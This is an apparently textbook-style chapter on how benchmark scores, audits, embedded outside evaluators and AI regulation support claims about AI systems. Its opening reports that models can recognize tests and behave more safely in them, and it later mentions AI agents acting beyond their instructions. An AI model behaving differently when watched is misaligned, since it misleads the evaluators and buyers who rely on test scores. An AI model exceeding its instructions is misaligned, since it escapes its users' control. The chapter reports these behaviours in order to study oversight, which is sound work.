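Safety scores can also mislead because there is evidence that a model can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time in ordinary use and never when its input looks like a test. If 80% of a benchmark's items look like tests, the benchmark will show a rate of $0.2 \times 5\% = 1\%$, a fifth of the true figure. Adding more items of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. It is much less certain how often models behave this way than that they can. Researchers usually compare how a model behaves when its instructions suggest that somebody is watching and when they don't, and the results depend on how they set up the comparison. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who survey 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, therefore want any claim about test recognition to state the conditions,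 the number of cases and the scoring method. Until better methods exist, a low rate of harmful answers on a benchmark is weaker evidence than a high one, since a model has no obvious reason to behave worse when it recognizes a test.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Nobody can run a five-year trial for every claim about every model, so buyers need a way to decide how much evidence is enough. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose first asking whether a claim is about something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra, or about an abstract concept, such as reasoning. They then ask how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured, because claims that go further need more evidence.

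If a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it is a fairly small step to claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and anyone with the textbook can check. Claiming that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger step, because there is no single result to check that claim against. The table applies the same approach to the vendor's triage assistant.

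| Claim based on a 95% exam score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It will answer other licensing questions correctly | The exam covers the right topics, and the score holds up on new questions in other formats |
| It will assign the right urgency at this hospital | Exam scores predict results on the hospital's own cases |
| It reasons like a doctor | A clear definition of medical reasoning, agreement with other tests of it, and evidence that the score isn't mostly memorized facts |
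| Buying it will improve care | Better results for patients when staff use it |

The second claim can be true even if the third is false or meaningless. A hospital could use exam scores that reliably predicted good triage without knowing what ability they reflected, just as the employer could with the block test. But the evidence on whether medical exam scores predict results in use is missing or unfavourable.

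Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, so the benchmark gives reasonable support to claims about multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives little support to claims about general reasoning, because the GPQA paper had not compared its scores with those on other reasoning tests or established how far they reflect reasoning rather than specialized knowledge. To use a GPQA score as evidence for a claim about medical diagnosis, a company would also have to show that scientific and medical reasoning are closely related.

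Salaudeen and colleagues' framework is less strict than the approach of Wallach and colleagues, who want people to define a concept before they build a test for it. A flawed benchmark can still support a narrow claim, and since thousands of benchmarks already exist, it makes sense to ask what each is good for. But the narrow claim is often useless to the person making the decision, because a hospital, for example, doesn't need software that answers exam questions. The framework also requires judgement at every step. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and they have not tested whether people who use the framework make better decisions.

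Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), based on work by Salaudeen and colleagues, gives non-specialists three questions to start with: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? For decisions, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand how much risk is acceptable, demanding stronger evidence where errors could do more harm, having developers, experts and outside auditors review the evidence together, and publishing the reasons for the decision. For example, they say claims about medical triage need strict conditions and independent replication, but claims about a puzzle game don't.

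Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers can and should test medical benchmarks against real clinical data, which is much cheaper than running a trial. As a first attempt, they made a small comparison of licensing questions with matched hospital cases, and the model that did better on the exam questions did worse on the cases. They want future medical benchmarks to be accepted only if they pass such tests.

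Hospital records have weaknesses too. They contain doctors' decisions, which may have been wrong, and a benchmark built from one hospital's records may not suit another hospital, as the sepsis results suggest. But checking a product against records takes weeks instead of years and puts no patient at risk, so it is a sensible way to reject bad products early.

A product that passes could then run silently, scoring new patients without showing staff the results. The four health systems in the sepsis study ran Epic's old model this way after switching to the new one, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients. A hospital could learn from a silent run how many alerts to expect and how many would be right, but not what nurses do when an alert appears. To learn that, it could turn the triage assistant on in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long seriously ill patients waited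 for a doctor with and without it.

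## Auditing whole systems and the organisations behind them

A trial in randomly chosen weeks would show the hospital whether its triage assistant helps patients. The hospital still wouldn't know why the vendor chose a particular alert threshold, whether an engineer had warned that the product did badly with elderly patients, or who at the company could withdraw it. In a system audit, auditors look into these questions by also reading the company's records and interviewing its staff.

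Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, illustrate the difference with a power plant that generates electricity reliably while polluting the area around it. Tests of its output would find nothing wrong. For the triage assistant, an auditor would ask about several things that an exam benchmark leaves out:

- Purpose: is the assistant meant to advise a nurse or to replace one?
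- Affected people: which patients could it harm, and did anyone consult them?
- Design decisions: who decided how many cases of overtriage were worth accepting to prevent one case of undertriage?
- Records: could an outsider reconstruct that decision a year later?
- Responsible people: who approved the release, and who can reverse it?
- Remedies: what will the company do for a patient whom the assistant wrongly sent back to the waiting room?

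Purpose comes first because it determines how much scrutiny a product needs. Medical device makers in the US already work this way. A flat wooden stick is a tongue depressor if its maker intends it for examining throats, but otherwise may just be a Popsicle stick. Similarly, an image-recognition program poses very different risks depending on whether people use it to find cats or tumours.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

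Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before a product launches. An outside auditor can often only send inputs to a finished product and study the outputs, sometimes after the product has hurt people. Employees can read the design documents, inspect the training data and question the engineers while there is still time to stop the launch.

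The framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is a document.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building it, how, and how it might fail | Map of the people involved; interview findings; first failure analysis |
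| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the findings with the company's principles and agree on changes | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

The paper's example is an invented company building a smile detector that makes photo booths take the picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the product team gives the auditors a requirements document and a statement of the principles the company claims to follow, such as fairness and privacy. The auditors do little with the software itself at this stage. They then write a review of who is likely to be affected, with help from independent experts and members of marginalized groups. At this point, the worst outcome seems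 to be a dissatisfied customer.

The booth looks less trivial at the mapping stage, when the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The booth could fail people who don't smile in a way it can detect, including some autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs, and anyone who wants a serious picture.

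The auditors also record who worked on the detector and what each person contributed, which makes decisions easier to trace later. This helps with the problem of "many hands", at least inside one company. In interviews, the auditors look for what the engineers' metrics leave out. Raji and colleagues point out that choosing between more false positives and more false negatives depends on values, and that nobody can settle the choice without stating those values.

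In the collection stage, the auditors check that the expected records exist, and may make the product team write any that are missing. Existing benchmark results enter the audit at this stage, usually in a model card, a short document about how a model performs. A datasheet describes a dataset. The smile detector's datasheet covers CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and shows that 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. The split by skin colour is 85.8% to 14.2%. (The paper gives darker-skinned people as the majority, but it seems to have swapped the labels.) If the test photographs have a similar mix, a high accuracy score mostly reflects how well the detector works on younger faces.

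The auditors then run new tests based on the failure analysis instead of a standard set. For the booth, they might use pictures designed to confuse the detector. They rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining how likely a failure is with how severe it would be. They estimate likelihood partly from the test results, and severity from the earlier interviews and impact assessment. In the example, the detector works worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the company's fairness principle. Because the booth handles images of faces, the auditors also flag a privacy risk, which no accuracy test would have found.

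The reflection stage ends with decisions about what to change and whether to go ahead with the product. The engineers might retrain the model on more varied faces. Other fixes are outside the model, such as having the booth ask for permission on its screen and leaving the smile trigger off by default. With those changes, the company could approve the product. Raji and colleagues also imagine a client who wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. For that tool, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

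The design history file holds all these documents so that somebody can reconstruct the main decisions later. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea from medical device makers, who have to keep such files.

Both clients are invented, and the paper reports no audit of a real product, so it offers no evidence that the framework prevents harm. It also leaves open one of the hardest questions, which is how close to equal the detector's performance across groups must be before the company can launch it. Internal auditors also work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a larger system of checks.

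### Model cards and how developers fill them in

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- or two-page document with nine sections. These cover the model's basic details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use should also warn against unsuitable uses, for example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

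Their most important recommendation is to break the results down by group, and by combinations of groups. They explain why with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman could get neither job. Test results can hide the same problem, because a model can have acceptable average results for women and for darker-skinned people but terrible results for darker-skinned women.

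A good card for the triage assistant's model could warn the hospital that the developer had tested the model only on adults, or that it missed urgent cases more often in patients over 75. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. They also allowed companies to keep sensitive details private.

Developers tend to describe how they built a model and leave out where it fails. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded by October 2022 to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Of these, 32,111, or about 43%, had a model card, a document that describes the model (the paper prints 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

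| Section of the card | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, contained what the researchers' software recognized as results. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which don't show how the model did for different groups. The software searched for keywords and common themes, so it would have missed some results that developers put elsewhere or worded unusually. Many of the uploads were also probably small experiments that nobody meant to use in a hospital.

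One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. So developers have some reason to write cards, and lack of time is a poor excuse for not having even a basic one. Reporting how a model performs for different groups of people takes far longer, because the developer has to run those tests first.

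*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found fuller cards in a sample of 100 from the same website. More than 90% covered the model's design, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 60% named unsuitable uses. Safety tests, bias and limitations came up often but rarely in any depth. The two studies chose and counted cards differently, so this doesn't prove that documentation improved after 2022, but they found much the same weaknesses.

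### Three layers of audit

A model card describes a model, but a hospital may be buying a product that a vendor built on another company's model. An audit of either company alone could miss a problem. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) therefore proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the processes of the company that develops the model, mainly how it makes decisions. A model audit examines the model before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. Benchmarks are most useful in the model audit.

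Mökander and colleagues argue that these audits give real assurance only when auditors coordinate them. If a model audit finds that the model misreads abbreviations, the people auditing the triage assistant need to know so that they can check whether the fault causes undertriage. The governance auditors can check whether the developer has any procedure for warning the vendors who use its model. If the three teams don't share their findings, each could do its work well and the hospital might still not hear about the problem.

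The plan is sensible, but it depends on companies giving auditors access and passing on the findings. A vendor may have little power to get records from a large AI company. Mökander and colleagues suggest that companies building on a model could also face governance audits, which would at least make someone responsible for requesting those records.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Mitchell and colleagues recount that Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) later tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled them by gender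 and skin type.

The products seemed fairly accurate overall, with error rates of 6.3% to 12.1%. But they were wrong about darker-skinned women 20.8% to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men no more than 0.8% of the time. The overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates $e_g$, weighted by each group's share of the photographs $w_g$:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g.$$

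For IBM, with darker-skinned women first, then darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, this gives

$$0.213 \times 34.7 + 0.250 \times 12.0 + 0.233 \times 7.1 + 0.303 \times 0.3 \approx 12.1.$$

IBM's overall error would have been about 7.5% if darker-skinned women had made up 5% of the photographs instead of 21.3%, with the other groups in the same proportions to one another. The product would have looked much better, even though its error rate for those women would have been just as high. Most of the faces in earlier public test sets were light-skinned, so average error rates on those sets could easily have hidden the problem.

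Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
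| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The audit probably hastened the improvements at the three companies it named, since the timing fits and the biggest improvement was for the group it had highlighted. But the follow-up can't show how much of the improvement came from being publicly named. That would require comparing the change at those companies with the change at others, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so their error rates could have been falling too. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and the three may have been planning updates anyway.

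The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so a company that knew about the test could have tuned its product to them, just as AI developers can train models on leaked benchmark items. Results on new photographs would have been better evidence that the products had improved for darker-skinned women in general. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether an employer or a police force should be guessing people's gender from photographs.

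*Gender Shades* shows how much a benchmark can contribute to accountability. It was a fixed test with a simple metric, but the researchers broke down the results by group, named the companies and later retested their systems.

### Access, independence and consequences

Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' permission because the products were on sale, but an auditor who wants to know how a company handles warnings from its own staff needs access to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using the model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and wanted this kind of access for itself, so it has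 an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because testing a model can't show what a manager does with the result.

Access doesn't guarantee that an audit will have consequences. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, academics, civil society groups, law firms and consultants, and concluded that only some of them led to accountability. According to the summary in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), they advise auditors to decide why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how to assess it. In one successful case, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok in 2023 for improperly using children's data. The office could impose that penalty itself, whereas an academic with the same evidence could only have published it and relied on others to act.

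Birhane and colleagues also warn about "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look accountable without being accountable. The triage assistant's vendor, for example, could pay a consultant to check a few documents, keep the report private and then, perhaps accurately, describe the product as "independently audited" in its brochure.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, looked at how auditing works in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for AI, and that much depends on the institutions around them. If the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, decides what the auditor may see and owns the report, the auditor has a strong reason to please the company. If someone else paid the fee, that would remove only one of these pressures.

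Auditors also need a standard to audit against, as accountants have when they check a company's books. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor therefore has to rely on judgement, which makes it more important for outsiders to see the evidence, but this evidence is what companies are most reluctant to publish.

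### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, though no law required it. The change followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

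The earlier terms were much stricter. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The October 15 update announced that METR staff had started work under this arrangement, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

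The details appear in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can make them remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are designed. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

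A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo Research's terms appear in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and in statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, explained its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

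| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories, set beforehand | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
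| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last restriction on Transluce is serious. Its staff will examine at least one internal model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and it will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It also acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

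METR plans two assessments at OpenAI and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An auditor that the audited company might one day buy would struggle to seem independent, however honest its staff were.

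Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the people with the most to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

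Anthropic's written terms look better, but it has redacted extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5 and estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this report, although the terms it had announced three weeks earlier covered only narrow categories. This may be because the work began in August, before those terms existed.

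METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that a well-informed outsider doubted the company's judgement on this point.

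According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment but received free use of the company's models. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small for the job and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

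Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can punish the bank. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass Anthropic or alert a regulator, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

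A dispute in the UK shows how the redactions affect a forum that wants to ask questions. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's research assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that reasons for not publishing the information did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. The committee wanted its copy by December 11.

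## Benchmark scores as evidence in law and regulation

METR and the other outside evaluators work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. A law can require a company to give its test results to a regulator and fine it if it refuses. Existing rules mostly require companies to test their systems and record the results, but they rarely specify which test to use or what score is good enough.

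### The EU's accuracy rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the broadest of these laws. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it would cover the vendor in the hospital example.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The vendor must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and names no metric. It asks the European Commission only to work with specialist measurement bodies to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

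To apply this rule to a triage assistant, somebody has to choose the metrics, decide how to measure and balance them, and set a passing threshold. Any of these choices can change which product looks better. The two assistants described earlier each misjudged 100 patients in 1,000, so both vendors could truthfully declare 90% accuracy. But if the rule allowed undertriage of no more than 2% of patients, the assistant that undertriaged 10 would pass and the one that undertriaged 90 would fail.

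Other articles limit the vendor's freedom a little. The vendor has to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the product's purpose. Where appropriate, it must also state in the instructions how the product performs for particular groups of people, much as Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to do. But the vendor sets the thresholds itself, and for most of the listed uses it also checks its own compliance before selling the product.

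These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of July 8, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. A triage assistant that also counts as a medical device may fall under the later date. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would follow, so "appropriate" may have a more definite meaning by the time the duties apply. Until then, a hospital that wants undertriage figures has to ask for them in its contract.

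### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess using benchmarks and other tools. Annex XIII lists factors the Commission may consider when it classifies a model, including benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users.

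The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), but it sets no benchmark score that would put a model in this class. A company can calculate the number of operations before training ends, and can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test. The measure is still crude, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different abilities. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation.

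Article 55 requires the makers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. The makers must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and test it. These powers make the Commission a forum in Bovens's sense.

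Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Eriksson and colleagues note that its first two drafts listed benchmarks as one way to assess risk. Under the final version, published in July 2025, companies should also make sure that their evaluations are free of methodological faults, that the results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. Of the instruments discussed here, the code comes closest to setting a standard for the validity of benchmarks themselves, but it doesn't name any benchmark that meets the standard or specify how much evidence of validity is enough.

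### Guidance from NIST and a Chinese standard

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations document how they test a system, show that it is valid and reliable, and record the limits of those findings.

NIST's newer guidance, which is also voluntary, deals with benchmarks directly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation, but thinks they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

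In one response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of AI agents. Agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, and another has an 80% chance of completing each task on each attempt. Both score about 80%, but a company could safely give the first agent those 80 tasks, while the second might fail at any of them.

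Another NIST document, AI 800-3, covers how to estimate a model's "generalized accuracy", meaning its expected accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark's items came from. NIST uses a statistical model that accounts for each item's difficulty, and demonstrates it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It would help a buyer decide whether one model's lead is real, but not whether the benchmark contains the right kind of questions.

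That second problem gets little attention even in documents written for specialists. A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, the two stages where most questions about validity arise.

China has gone further in setting numerical requirements. GB/T 45654, a national standard from 2025, covers the security of generative AI services. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but regulators review many of these services before launch, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, providers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the service's answers had to be acceptable. The document also limited refusals to 5% on a set of questions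 that services ought to answer, to discourage them from refusing everything.

Under these rules, a provider must reach a known score on questions it writes itself. Two services that both report 92% may therefore have answered questions of very different difficulty.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | What it asks for | Standard for the benchmark itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, with the metrics declared | None |
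| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | Standardized, state-of-the-art evaluations | No specific test of validity |
| EU code of practice | No, but following it helps to show compliance | Rigorous evaluations of serious risks | Validity and reproducibility in general terms |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Documented testing | General advice |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Good practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Advice, with no pass mark |
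| GB/T 45654 | Recommended national standard | Documented security testing | None |

Li and colleagues point out that the AI Act, the NIST framework and the Chinese standard all call for documented evidence, but none requires a specific academic benchmark. A company can therefore comply by carefully documenting a result from a poor test. Asking for an audit of the benchmark would help, but Li and colleagues found in their own work that such audits can fail without anyone noticing.

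### New York's impact ratio

New York City wrote a metric into law with Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers can't use such software unless they give candidates the required notices and make sure an independent auditor checks the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit.

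The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that did best:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the ratio for women is $0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6$. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it might be liable under other discrimination laws.

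A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to tell why the rates differ, whether the women the software rejected were qualified, or whether the software picks good workers. An employer that chose people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss software that rejects nearly everyone over 50 or nearly everyone with a disability.

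The ratio also does not reflect the number of applicants. It is 0.6 if 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men get interviews, and also if 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men do. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases. With the small groups, its 95% margin of error is about 42 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the large groups, the margin is about 4 points.

If software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is $0.01 / 0.09$, or about 0.11.

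### How employers complied

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Whether it does so depends partly on how much weight the employer gives to the score, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but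 can't tell how many don't. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well recommend not publishing, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum.

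Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, all that they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the collection was larger and each audit contains many ratios, only one of which had to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

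The numbers themselves were often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Let $a$ be the number of known applicants from a group, $s$ the number of those whom the software selected, and $x$ the number of applicants of unknown race or sex. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

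For example, suppose the software selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants and 50% of the best-performing group. The published ratio is 0.8. With another 50 applicants of unknown race, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, which would make the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. (A ratio above 1 would mean that this was really the best-performing group.)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, in which every unknown applicant belonged to one group. They consider this unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

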